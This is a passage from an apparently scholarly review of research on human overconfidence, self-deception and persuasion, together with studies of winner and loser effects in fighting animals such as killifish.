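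None of this easily explains why experienced tournament chess players overrate themselves. They can hardly have been surprised by how hard chess is, and they can look up their rivals' ratings. Ratings err in both directions, so rational estimates of true ability should have been close to the ratings on average. Some of the excess could be boasting, since the survey didn't reward accuracy, but their overconfidence is harder to explain as an artifact than that of people taking an unfamiliar quiz.

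### Whether the unskilled are unaware of it

Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people in the bottom quarter on tests of logic, grammar and humor scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to see that they lack it, as when someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't spot his own mistakes.

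Much of the worst performers' overconfidence would appear even if they knew themselves as well as the best performers do. Suppose nobody knows how they did, and everyone guesses the 60th percentile because the test felt easy. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, overrate themselves by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average is 87.5, underrate themselves by 27.5. If the test feels hard and everyone guesses the 35th percentile, the bottom quarter overrate themselves by only 22.5 points while the top quarter underrate themselves by 52.5, so the best performers seem less self-aware. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found in 2006 that the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst on difficult tasks.

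Luck in the test scores exaggerates the pattern further, as Dawson and de Meza's reanalysis assumed. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this objection in 2002, as did Phillip Ackerman and his coauthors. Kruger and Dunning replied that correcting for unreliable tests reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They also pointed to an experiment in which a short lesson in logic helped the weakest students see how badly they had done, which luck wouldn't explain.

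One way to deal with luck is to group people by their scores on one test, then compare their beliefs about a second test with their results on it. The second experiment by Benoît and colleagues allows this because participants took a five-question practice quiz before the main quiz. The 31 people who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71% chance of reaching the top half on the main quiz, and 71% of them did. The 36 people who got three or four right were almost as confident, at just under 70%, but only about 40% of them reached the top half. Unlucky scores on the main quiz can't explain this difference, because the groups were based only on practice scores.

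These groups are small, but their results agree with the chess survey and count against Dawson and de Meza's finding that the most able people are the most overconfident.

### Being too sure

Overprecision survives these criticisms best. Moore and Healy's participants gave a probability for every possible quiz score, which showed how sure they were as well as what they expected. The ranges they thought were about 90% likely to contain the true score did so only 73% of the time. The gap appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and for their own scores and other people's.

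The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy was largest when they knew least. The ranges they gave contained the true score 55% of the time before a quiz and about 85% afterward. Moore and Healy report that asking the question in other ways can change the size of the gap but does not make people underconfident. Their own theory does not explain the gap.

The most robust of the three errors therefore does little to support the contest theories, and in some contests it would make an animal more timid. An animal that is too sure of its judgments treats a probable loss as a near-certain one. The deer that should fight whenever his chance of winning exceeds 30% would judge a true 40% chance to be, say, 20%, and avoid a contest worth entering.

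### Whether the bias appears where the theories predict it

A real bias would support Johnson and Fowler's model only if people were more overconfident when the prize was more valuable and when they were less certain about the rival, and were underconfident when fighting was too harmful.

Moore and Healy's experiment offered the same prize for every quiz, up to $25 depending on rank, and people who did badly lost nothing they already had. If the contest model described these quizzes, people should have overrated themselves against their rivals on easy and hard quizzes alike. They overrated themselves by half a point on the easy quizzes but underrated themselves by more than a point on the hard ones. The people who were least sure of the other person's score overrated their advantage more on easy quizzes and underrated it more on hard ones, so uncertainty about the rival didn't consistently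 make people bolder. Regression to prior expectations predicts both the overrating and the underrating, while the contest model predicts only the overrating.

A defender of the model could reply that selection shaped our beliefs about physical rivals, not about opponents in a trivia quiz, and that the participants could not choose whether to claim the resource or withdraw. This reply is fair, but it would also rule out most of the laboratory evidence that supporters cite for human overconfidence.

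Benoît and colleagues tried to make success matter more to some participants by telling them that they were about to take an intelligence test, and that intelligent people tend to earn more, enjoy better health and live longer. The others heard only that they would solve puzzles. The two groups placed similar bets. This is weak evidence against an effect of prize size, because the money at stake was the same for both groups and the sample was small. The chess players also fit the model poorly, since their bias persisted even though public ratings make rivals unusually easy to judge.

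Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, criticizes error management theory on similar grounds. According to the theory, optimism should occur where trying and failing does little harm and success brings a large benefit. To test this, we need to know what a person will do because of the belief. An animal that thinks it may have seen a snake jumps away, so the resulting act is obvious. But someone who tells a psychologist that she is unlikely to be mugged may be avoiding dangerous streets or doing nothing, so we can't say whether her optimism is a minor mistake or a harmful one. She may even be optimistic because she already plans to be careful, in which case the belief didn't produce the plan.

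Where researchers have linked optimism to behavior, the results often go against the theory. During a flu outbreak on a college campus, students who were unrealistically optimistic about their risk had less intention of taking precautions such as washing their hands. This counts against Haselton and Nettle's suggestion that optimism about health is really confidence that one's healthy habits will work. Optimism can also make failure more expensive. A man who is sure that his business will succeed keeps putting money into it, and may lose his savings on what began as a small gamble. Jefferson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, citing a study of men with HIV in which optimism went with healthier behavior. She also accepts that harm in some areas of life isn't conclusive, because selection depends on the overall effect.

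Her other argument is that some influences on optimism have no obvious connection with the benefits of trying or the harm from failing. People become less optimistic when they have more information, which any of the theories could explain. But they are also less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions, and more optimistic when they can picture a typical victim who is unlike themselves. For example, a smoker who thinks of heart attacks as something that happens to overweight executives may feel safe because he is thin. Jefferson adds that if people can give more realistic answers when they have to defend them, they probably had a realistic view available all along. That fits both self-deception in the strict sense and ordinary exaggeration.

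Supporters of error management theory could say that optimism evolved for immediate dangers and opportunities, and that it misfires when people think about distant illnesses or new businesses. Jefferson considers this possible, although Haselton and Nettle apply the theory to modern goals such as success in college. Jefferson proposes testing this version of the theory with events in the near future for which the available action is clear.

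A paid contest would meet her conditions and could also test Johnson and Fowler's predictions. The experimenter would let people enter or decline a match, varying the prize and the fine for losing but keeping the opponent and the task the same. Before each decision, participants would choose between bets on the match and lotteries, as the wrestlers did, for a reward that was the same in every match. People with accurate beliefs and a flexible decision rule would enter more matches as the prize rose, but their bets would imply the same chance of winning. If confidence adapts to the stakes, as in error management theory, their bets should become more optimistic as the prize rises and turn pessimistic when the fine is much larger than the prize. Johnson and Fowler's agents have one bias for life, so unchanged bets would not refute their basic model. But a fixed bias can't explain why people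 overrate themselves against rivals on easy tasks and underrate themselves on hard ones.

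## Whether overconfident people persuade others, gain status and deter rivals

Trivers's theory predicts that people will overrate themselves more when they have someone to convince, and that their sincerity will make them more convincing. Several experiments have tested both predictions by paying people to persuade others and asking them in private what they believed. Fewer have tested whether confidence brings status or makes rivals give way.

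### Confidence before an audience

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 if they convinced "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The others, who would later play the employers, did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately stated their chance of being among the top two in their group, under a payment rule that made an honest answer the most profitable.

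The people who expected an interview gave themselves a 62.0% chance on average, and the others gave themselves 57.8%. This difference is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if one very pessimistic person in the second group is excluded. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people, the gap was larger, at 60.8% against 54.4%. Across both experiments, the gap was about 6 percentage points, or 0.31 standard deviations.

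The answers should have averaged 50%, because only two people in each group of four can be in the top two. The experiments therefore avoid the main objection to the surveys of drivers, and even people with nobody to persuade showed overplacement. The prospect of an interview accounts for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence in the first experiment and about 60% in the second. Trivers's theory could explain the rest if people maintain a flattering view of themselves in case they need it, but several other theories could explain it too.

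People had little financial reason to avoid a small exaggeration. The prize for an accurate answer was €3, and someone who reported 61% instead of their true estimate of 55% would have lost about half a cent on average. Still, the answers were confidential, so contestants had nothing obvious to gain by overstating them.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, had 600 Americans answer 30 general-knowledge questions online. Half wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their scores, with a bonus for the most accurate. The other half made their estimates before they knew about the essay. Both groups got about 24 questions right. The essay writers thought they had got 23.2 right and the others 22.5, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both groups underrated their scores, so writing the essay only made people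 less underconfident about them. Both overrated their rank, the essay writers by 23 percentage points and the others by 19. When Soldà and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 100 students in an Australian laboratory, the essay writers overrated their scores by 1.3 questions, while the others underrated theirs by 1.6.

The essay writers may have convinced themselves by listing reasons why they had done well. Their confidence would then be a result of persuading others, not a preparation for it. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants became more confident before they spoke to anyone, which is better evidence for Trivers's theory.

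Soldà and colleagues also let some participants check ten answers of their choice. Online, the people who had to write the essay first chose questions that they had got right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the people who had to estimate their scores first. The essay writers' choices were representative, since 80% was also their success rate on the whole test. The other group checked a disproportionate number of their mistakes, which is sensible for someone who wants an accurate estimate, because you learn little from checking an answer you are sure of. The essay writers chose a flattering sample only in the laboratory, where its success rate was 12 percentage points above their true one.

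### Persuading oneself about other things

People also adopt convenient beliefs about things other than their own ability. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017), Smith, Trivers and von Hippel paid people to present a man called Mark as either good or bad. Von Hippel said in Scientific American's *Living a Lie* that the participants processed information about Mark in a biased way, convinced themselves, and then convinced others.

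Competitive debating provides a test outside the laboratory, because tournaments assign debaters to a side at random and give them fifteen minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. Before the assignment, the two sides held the same beliefs. After the fifteen minutes, debaters supporting a motion rated facts in its favor as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 6 points more confident that their side would win the debates in other rooms. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did little to close these gaps.

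Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 had no clear effect, which suggests that the debaters believed what they reported. But even with the larger prize, reporting a belief 7 points too high would have cost a debater only about 25 cents on average.

The debaters' beliefs about the motion shifted, but the experiment didn't measure overconfidence in their own ability. It is also unclear why they persuaded themselves. Judges know that debaters don't choose their side, so a debater has less to gain from seeming sincere than a job applicant does. Debaters may come to believe their case simply because they have spent fifteen minutes thinking of arguments for it. On average, they listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance explained 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

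Wishful beliefs can arise even when there is nobody to persuade. In *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence*, Rossi-Goldthorpe, Leong and colleagues (2021) showed 663 people blends of a face and a scene and asked which was stronger. The participants then saw a partner's bet on the answer and judged the same image again. The bets were right only half the time, but people leaned toward the bets of a partner whose success earned them money and away from those of a competitor, especially when the image was most ambiguous. Self-deception and overconfidence were associated with people's sense that their own performance was unstable, not with the measures of social influence. A changed answer about an ambiguous image is a loose measure of self-deception, but the result suggests that uncertainty may be enough to produce wishful beliefs.

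### Whether observers believe confident people

Able or charming people may be both more confident and more convincing, so a test of whether confidence persuades has to vary confidence at random. Schwardmann and van der Weele did this by giving contestants deliberately unreliable feedback before the interviews. Each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls if the contestant was in the top two, and 5 if not. A black ball was therefore good news, but each contestant had a one in four chance of getting the wrong news.

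Each contestant then met four employers in turn and said one sentence to each, giving a percentage chance of being in the top two. The employers watched for a few more seconds before rating the contestant, and they earned more for accurate ratings. Among contestants with the same result, those who had seen a black ball were rated 5.7 points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimated that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's rating by 0.32 points, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.57.

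The effect was almost as large, at 0.29, among contestants who had stated the same percentage, so the employers must have responded to something besides the words, such as voice or posture. This result is the most direct support for Trivers's idea that people are more convincing when they believe their own boasts, although it rests on only 96 contestants.

The benefit of self-deception was small. If an upcoming interview raises people's confidence by 6 points, and each of those points raises the employer's rating by 0.32 points, self-deception raises the rating by about 2 points. The employers' ratings of the four contestants also had to add up to 200%, so one contestant could gain only at the expense of the others. If all four had raised their confidence equally, none would have benefited.

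Listeners may also learn to ignore confidence, as Gangestad's objection to the theory would predict. In a third of the sessions, the employers first took a three-minute lesson on the signs of lying. They rated the contestants who really were in the top two much higher, and private confidence did not raise their ratings further. However, very few contestants in those sessions happened to receive misleading news, so the data can't separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

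The evidence from written persuasion is weaker. Soldà and colleagues' reviewers guessed that people who wrote their essay before estimating their score had got 22.4 questions right, compared with 21.8 for the others. Among participants who chose their own feedback, each extra question that writers believed they had got right was estimated to raise the reviewers' guess by about 0.6. This estimate assumes that writing the essay first affected the reviewers only by making the writer more confident. But people who have just tried to estimate their score honestly may also write a more restrained essay, whatever they believe. The published abstract reports only "suggestive evidence" of an effect on persuasion.

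### Students who rated each other

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied 73 first-year students in London who met in small tutorial groups. After the first tutorial, the students privately predicted their own and each classmate's grade and rank on the next assignment, earning £1 for each correct prediction. Lamba and Nityananda measured a student's self-deception as her own prediction minus her actual grade, and her deception of others as her classmates' median prediction minus the same grade. The two measures correlated at 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. Six weeks later, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47.

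Because both measures subtract the same grade, bad luck on the assignment would raise both. Lamba and Nityananda therefore compared students who got the same grade, and still found that those who expected to do better impressed their classmates more.

Overconfident students can be overrated by their classmates without anyone being deceived. Suppose a student who usually gets an A and one who usually gets a C both get a B this time, and everyone had predicted their usual grades. The first student then counts as overconfident and overrated, and the second as underconfident and underrated, although everyone judged their abilities correctly. This could explain part of the result for ranks, where students' predictions about themselves and each other were both moderately accurate. It is less likely to explain the result for grades, because neither kind of prediction was related to the grades students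 got. Some groups may instead have expected more generous marking than others, which would raise predictions about everyone in them. In the first week, students who overrated their own grades did tend to overrate their classmates' grades too.

Even if some students were overrated, their confidence may not have been the reason. A student who speaks fluently in a tutorial might impress both herself and her classmates. Lamba and Nityananda's correlations can't rule out this explanation, but Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment does for its own results, because the feedback it gave was random.

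### Status and popularity

Confidence would matter more to natural selection if it brought lasting status than if it only helped someone through an interview. *The Cocksure Conundrum* (Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel, 2022) cites 2012 work by Cameron Anderson and colleagues, which found that peers gave overconfident people higher status in both short-term and long-term groups. Anderson's team also found that prompting people to want status inflated their self-ratings on skills that bring status in business.

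Sean Murphy, Fiona Barlow and von Hippel followed 894 high-school boys over two school years. Soldà and colleagues report that boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. Because the overconfidence came first, popularity is less likely to have caused it. But an outgoing boy might both overrate his sporting ability and make friends easily, so the study doesn't establish that overconfidence made the boys more popular.

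These benefits might disappear once people discover that someone is less able than he seems. Lamba and Nityananda expected their correlations to weaken as students got to know each other, but they had not weakened after six more weeks of tutorials. This was a weak test, because classmates can discuss a subject for weeks without seeing each other's marks. A boy's sporting ability is easier for his schoolmates to see, which makes the result on popularity more surprising.

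Ronay and colleagues argue that life in ancestral groups limited overconfidence, whereas people in modern organizations can move on before they face the consequences of their failures. They say that companies favor overconfident candidates for chief executive, even though such leaders are more likely to make investments that destroy value and to commit fraud in their financial reports. If this argument is right, experiments with strangers exaggerate how much overconfidence benefited our ancestors.

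### Why men might be more overconfident than women

Ronay and colleagues also use the social benefits of confidence to explain why men tend to be more overconfident than women. They start from Trivers's 1972 theory of parental investment. To have a child, a woman has to invest in pregnancy, birth and nursing, while a man has to invest only the few minutes that sex takes. Women therefore have more reason to be choosy, and men vary more in how many children they have. Many men in the past had none, while the Moroccan sultan Moulay Ismail reportedly had 888. When a few winners have most of the children, risky competition is more likely to be worthwhile. If overconfidence attracts mates and drives off rivals, selection should have favored it more strongly in men.

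Like Dawson, they add that the qualities women look for in men, such as the ability to gain resources, are hard to observe. Attractiveness is easy to see, so confidence can do less to exaggerate it.

The evidence supports some steps of this argument better than others. Ronay and colleagues cite a 2016 study of 33 non-industrial societies in which men's status predicted how many children they had. They also cite many studies in which men overrated themselves more than women did, including one in which 70% of men and 30% of women overestimated their performance at work. But they acknowledge that researchers have often tested traditionally masculine skills. Under their theory, women should be more overconfident than men in areas where women compete more, such as attractiveness. As possible support, they note that women's ratings of their own attractiveness agree less with other people's ratings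 (a correlation of 0.29) than men's do (0.53). But this doesn't show that women overrate themselves, because the correlation could also be low if they underrated themselves to varying degrees.

If men evolved to be more overconfident because overconfidence benefits them more, studies should find that larger benefit. In Lamba and Nityananda's study, where 85% of the students were women, the link between self-ratings and classmates' ratings did not depend on sex. The theory would then have to depend on status being worth more to men, rather than on men's confidence being more convincing. That fits the evidence about children, though differences in upbringing could still explain the gap in confidence.

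### Whether confidence makes rivals give way

Gary Charness, Aldo Rustichini and Jeroen van de Ven (2018) found that people were more likely to overstate their strengths when discouraging an opponent from entering a contest was the best strategy. According to Soldà and colleagues, they also found signs that people were not fully aware of exaggerating. The experiment shows that people use claims of confidence strategically, but a person with accurate beliefs could make the same claims. Deterrence would favor false beliefs only if rivals gave way more readily to people who believe their own boasts.

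Soldà, Ke and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Absolute Versus Relative Success* (2021). They paired 298 people, mostly students in France, with partners of similar ability. Each pair built up a joint prize by answering quiz questions. Each person then saw a ball whose color indicated, with 75% reliability, which partner had answered more questions correctly.

The partners had to divide the prize into shares of 70% and 30%. If both claimed the larger share, they could argue by text for three minutes, but they couldn't reveal the color of their ball. After that the prize shrank steadily and was gone after 30 seconds. A person who gave in as soon as it started to shrink would get 30% of the full prize, but would get more by holding out if the partner gave in within about 17 seconds, while 70% of what remained was still more than 30% of the full prize.

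When one partner had received good news and the other bad news, the one with good news earned more. But pairs in which both had received good news earned less on average than pairs in which both had received bad news, because they lost more of the prize by holding out. Soldà and colleagues conclude that confidence helps people do better than their partners but lowers their earnings, and that this could explain why overconfidence is both common and harmful.

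A trait won't necessarily spread because its bearers do better than their partners. In the Hawk-Dove game, a Hawk always does better than the Dove it meets, yet Doves have more offspring than Hawks when most of the population are Hawks. To find out whether confidence would spread, we would need to compare confident and unconfident negotiators who faced the same kind of partner. If confidence lowers a negotiator's own earnings, selection in a large population would work against it, however often the negotiator earned more than the partner. Confidence could still spread where success depends on outranking a few people, as in a contest for one promotion.

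It is also unclear why confident negotiators did better than their partners. The partners may have noticed the negotiators' confidence and given way, as in the models where rivals respond to visible beliefs. Or the confident negotiators may have held out longer because they thought they deserved the larger share. In that case, someone with accurate beliefs could have done as well by holding out equally long.

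### How confidence spreads

If displays of confidence deter people, they should make observers less sure of themselves. Psychologists have often found that assertive behavior makes others more submissive. But across six studies in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021) found that confidence can spread from one person to another. People randomly assigned to work in pairs became more alike in how much they overrated their own rank. In a controlled experiment, people who observed overconfident peers became more overconfident themselves. The effect lasted for days, carried over to other tasks, and spread from one person to a second and then to a third. People did not report being aware of it.

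Participants picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group, so overconfidence could still deter rivals from a hostile group. It seems less likely to deter classmates or colleagues, who may respond to a confident peer by becoming bolder.

The spread of overconfidence from person to person might explain why some groups are much more confident than others. Cheng and colleagues contrast the energy company Enron, where a former employee said that people thought they were smarter than everyone else, with the !Kung hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, who play down the size of their kills and criticize their own efforts. The !Kung example also gives reason to doubt that boasting always helped hunters in small groups.

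Cheng and colleagues did not try to establish why people copied confidence. Their participants may have been copying people who did well, but they may instead have been following a norm, imitating whoever they happened to see, or learning from people who seemed prestigious. Overconfidence could therefore spread without benefiting anyone. But Cheng and colleagues expect underconfidence to spread in the same way, so copying alone can't explain why overconfidence would be more common.

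### False beliefs and inflated claims

Schwardmann and van der Weele's first result is the best evidence that the prospect of persuading someone produces a false belief about oneself. Their participants answered in private and had no reason to exaggerate, yet the chances they gave themselves were, on average, too high to all be right. The laboratory version of Soldà and colleagues' essay experiment also points to false beliefs, although writing the essay may have produced them. In the online version, the essay writers estimated their scores more accurately than the other group did, and only their beliefs about their rank were more inflated. The debaters also acquired biased beliefs, but about the motion rather than themselves.

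Contestants in Charness and colleagues' study made inflated claims, but it is uncertain how much they believed those claims. The students in Lamba and Nityananda's study may have held false beliefs about themselves, but one grade is too unreliable to identify which students did.

In the experiments that varied confidence at random, participants could become overconfident without reasoning badly. A contestant or negotiator who becomes more confident after good news is responding sensibly, even if the news is wrong. These experiments can therefore show how a mistaken belief affects other people, but not that people deceive themselves to get that effect. None of the studies established self-deception in the strict sense, because none showed that the overconfident participants still unconsciously held an accurate view of themselves.

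## How winning and losing change animals' readiness to fight

In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, good news made contestants more confident even when it was wrong. Animals get similar news from fights. After a win, many animals attack more readily and are more likely to win again, even against a new opponent (the winner effect). After a loss, they give way sooner and are more likely to lose again (the loser effect). Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006), in *Modulation of aggressive behaviour by fighting experience*, interpret both effects as changes in how well an animal expects to fight. This might suggest that recent winners are overconfident.

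### Wins and losses assigned at random

An animal that wins one fight may win the next simply because it is strong, so experimenters test whether winning itself matters by choosing at random which animals will win. Much of this work uses the mangrove killifish, an aggressive fish two or three centimeters long. In *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects*, Lan and Hsu (2011) arranged wins by pairing fish with much smaller ones that had already lost several fights, and losses by pairing them with much larger habitual winners. Most of these fights lasted less than a minute. The next day, each fish met an opponent of its own size that had not fought the day before.

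Lan and Hsu staged 480 of these final contests. All 960 fish had fought an equal two months earlier, which sorted them roughly by ability, and had been assigned a win or a loss one month earlier. When the final contest ended without an exchange of attacks, the estimated odds of winning were about seven times as high for fish that had won the day before as for fish that had lost. The ratio was about 17 among fish that had lost a month earlier, but only about 3 among those that had won then. Ability, as measured two months earlier, had no clear effect on how strongly the fish reacted to winning or losing.

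Other species show similar effects. *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) describes an experiment on sticklebacks in which 65% of the assigned winners won their next contest and all of the assigned losers lost theirs. *Winner and loser effects* (Yan, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines 168 estimates from arachnids, crustaceans, fish, insects, mammals and reptiles. On average, winners won, and losers lost, about two-thirds of their later fights.

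The effects of a win or loss usually fade quickly. Lan and Hsu cite earlier studies in which a win affected pumpkinseed sunfish for less than an hour and sticklebacks for less than three hours, while the effect of a loss on sticklebacks began to fade after six hours. In killifish, the effect of a single fight usually becomes undetectable within four days. But when Lan and Hsu compared pairs of fish that had both lost a month earlier with pairs that had both won, the losers still took longer to display and attack.

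### Learning one's own strength

An animal that is unsure of its strength can learn from its results. Suppose that strong and weak animals are equally common, that a strong one beats a weak one 80% of the time, and that equals have even chances. Against a random opponent, a strong animal then wins 65% of its fights and a weak one wins 35%. An untested animal has a 50% chance of being strong. After one win, that chance becomes

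$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.65}{0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.35} = 65\%.$$

Further fights change the belief in the same way:

| Record so far | Chance that it is strong | Chance of beating a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 78% | 43.3% |
| One win | 65% | 39.5% |
| No fights, or a win and a loss | 50% | 35.0% |
| One loss | 35% | 30.5% |
| Two losses | 22% | 26.7% |

If the stakes are the same as for the deer, the animal should fight a strong rival when its chance of winning is above 30%. It should therefore keep fighting strong rivals after one loss but withdraw after two.

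This may help explain why the killifish that had lost a month earlier reacted so strongly to their latest fight. In the example, an animal with one loss will fight a strong rival if it wins its next contest and withdraw if it loses, while an animal with one win will fight either way. The latest result changes both animals' beliefs by the same amount, but only the earlier loser is close enough to the 30% threshold for that change to affect its behavior.

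### How the effects could evolve

*Modeling the evolution of winner and loser effects* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Dai and Goubault, 2016) distinguishes between models that assume these effects to study how they influence dominance hierarchies and models that study how the effects evolve. *On the evolution of pure winner and loser effects* (Mesterton-Gibbons, 1999) provided the first theory of their evolution. In its model, animals may judge their strength differently before any fight, after a win and after a loss, and they compete or yield based on that judgment. Models like this predict that young, inexperienced animals will not show a winner effect without a loser effect, and that when both occur, the loser effect will be larger and last longer.

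One possible reason, based on the table, is that an untested animal is already willing to fight a strong rival, so winning can't make it more willing, but enough losses will stop it from fighting.

In *Learning your own strength*, Fawcett and Johnstone (2010) asked how the effects of winning and losing should change with age. In their model, animals are either strong or weak, don't initially know which, and update their beliefs about their strength as they win or lose fights. Young animals should be very aggressive, because what they learn from an early fight helps them decide whether to enter later ones.

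Suppose that an animal gains 10 units by winning a fight and loses 10.5 by losing. An untested animal that fights a random opponent loses 0.25 units on average. But if it wins, its chance of winning a second fight rises to 54.5%, and that fight brings an average gain of about 0.67 units. If it loses the first fight, it can avoid the second. Since it has a 50% chance of winning the first, the option of a second fight adds about 0.34 units on average, more than the 0.25 it loses on the first. A young animal can therefore have good reason to enter a fight that would, on its own, leave it worse off on average, even if it doesn't overrate itself.

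Some strong animals in Fawcett and Johnstone's model lose their early fights, stop fighting, and never learn that they are strong. The model predicts that losses should affect young animals most, while wins should matter more to older ones. This is probably because an older animal with a poor record has already stopped fighting, so another loss would not change its behavior, but a win might lead it to fight again.

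There is little evidence for or against this prediction. In *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle*, neither a male's age nor the result of his first contest influenced the result of his second, so there was hardly any effect of earlier winning or losing for age to change.

In *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, Perkes and Laskowski (2025) simulated animals that can be any size and put any amount of effort into a fight. Each animal is unsure of its own size and puts in more effort the more likely it thinks it is to win. Unlucky animals tend to recover from early losses in this model, because they sometimes win even with little effort.

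Perkes and Laskowski identify two signs of Bayesian learning. First, a win or loss should change an experienced animal's opinion of itself less, because it already has plenty of evidence about its own strength. Second, surprising results should change that opinion more than expected ones. In the two-type example, beating a rival known to be strong raises the belief "I am strong" from 50% to 71%, while beating one known to be weak raises it to only 62%. An animal that raised its opinion of itself by a fixed step after each win would not make this distinction. Finding neither sign would be strong evidence against Bayesian learning, but finding both would not prove it, because a more elaborate rule of thumb could also produce them.

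The simulation may also explain why some studies find only brief effects. After 100 further fights, animals that had won an arranged contest still slightly overestimated their size on average, but the difference was usually too small to detect from how often they won.

### Whether losing matters more than winning

Winning and losing have effects of about the same size, according to a large analysis by Yan and colleagues. Researchers had long believed that losing has the stronger effect. *What sets the odds of winning and losing?* (Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof, 2006), a smaller analysis, estimated that a loss reduced an animal's chances of winning its next contest more than fivefold, while a win nearly doubled them. Some species respond more to losses and others to wins, so a good theory has to explain why they differ.

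The relative strength of winner and loser effects could vary partly because of the rule that turns beliefs into effort. Perkes and Laskowski give the example of an animal of size 50 that raises its estimate of its own size by 25 after a win, or lowers it by 25 after a loss, and then meets a rival of size 50. After a loss, it thinks it is half its rival's size, whereas after a win it thinks its rival is two-thirds of its own size, a less extreme mismatch. Equal changes in belief can therefore produce a slightly stronger loser effect, but other rules for choosing effort can make either effect stronger.

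The effect of losing may also depend on how much a loser gives up by not fighting. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (2022) models animals that learn their place in a group. In the model, losses had the strongest effects when most reproduction didn't depend on winning contests. A loser in such a group can stop competing for rank and still have offspring.

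Some animals don't fit the usual pattern. In a parasitic wasp whose females fight over hosts, researchers found a winner effect but no loser effect. One proposed explanation is that winning makes a female value the host more without changing her estimate of her own fighting ability. She would then fight harder for the same reason as the animals that overvalued food in Dugatkin and Dugatkin's simulation. In *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, male olive fruit flies that had lost twice fought longer and more successfully than inexperienced males. If losing had only taught them that they were weak, they should have given up sooner and been less successful.

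### Rivals, hormones and ability

Researchers gave killifish a win, a loss or no fight, then staged 300 contests between fish with every combination of these experiences. The fish that gave up did so sooner if it had recently lost, and this held at every stage of the contest. This suggests that fish judge themselves by their last result. If they could detect each other's past results, perhaps from smell or posture, the fish that gave up should also have done so sooner when its opponent had recently won, but the opponent's record made no detectable difference.

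Rivals in some other species do seem to notice whether an opponent has won or lost. Bergman and Moore (2005) exposed crayfish to the smell of other crayfish for five days. Those that had smelled winners became less likely to start or win fights, and those that had smelled losers became more likely to win.

Hormones are another possible cause, since testosterone and related hormones often accompany aggression. Earley, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, gave 270 killifish three wins, three losses or no fights over three days, and measured the hormones each fish released into the water. Wins and losses changed how the fish fought but had no consistent effect on their levels of cortisol, testosterone, 11-ketotestosterone (a related hormone in fish) or estradiol. However, fish with lower levels of the first three hormones reacted more strongly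 to their experiences, especially to losing.

Hormones play a larger part in other animals. Earley and colleagues report that Mozambique tilapia showed no winner effect if researchers had blocked their receptors for androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. Oliveira, Silva and Canário, in *Why do winners keep winning?*, found that androgens were involved in the winner effect but not the loser effect. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa* (2026) recounts that blocking the receptors for a signaling chemical called octopamine also eliminated the winner effect in crickets. These findings don't rule out learning, because a chemical change may be how an animal's body records its wins.

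Wins and losses might also change fighting ability itself, but the shortness of the arranged fights is evidence against this. A fish that retreats from a larger one after half a minute is unlikely to be badly hurt or exhausted a day later. Lan and Hsu give a weaker argument, that assigned results had no clear effect on how long killifish kept up a physical fight, whereas ability measured two months earlier did. But a fish that thinks it is stronger should also hold out longer, and in the 300-contest experiment the eventual losers' recent results did affect how long they held out.

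Winning may improve performance in people. Smith and Dukas randomly assigned people to win or lose a round of a shooting game by matching them against a weak or strong computer opponent. The winners did better in a second round against a standard opponent. A similar experiment with reading tests had the same result. Tenney and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant benefit from telling people to expect a high score. The results may differ because Smith and Dukas also gave people different tasks in the first round. A hard first task could tire or discourage someone without changing their opinion of their ability.

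A loss might also make an animal demand better odds before it fights again, without lowering its opinion of its fighting ability. As with the deer, its behavior outside contests could show whether that opinion or the odds it demands have changed.

### Whether fighters compare themselves with rivals

Biologists also use "self-assessment" to mean that an animal persists according to its own strength and ignores its rival's. They test this by looking at how long contests last. If animals compare themselves with their rivals, a contest should last longer when the loser is strong and end sooner when the winner is strong. If each considers only itself, the contest's length should depend only on the loser's strength, because the contest ends when the loser gives up.

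*Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (2025) combined results from 36 species. In the 22 species with the most harmful fights, stronger losers held out longer, but the winner's strength was unrelated to the length of the contest. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* (2025) similarly found that contests between groups were more likely to become physical when the losing group had more adult males. If groups compared themselves with their opponents, contests should have been less likely to become physical when the winning group had more adult males. The estimate was in the opposite direction, but it was too uncertain to show whether groups make this comparison.

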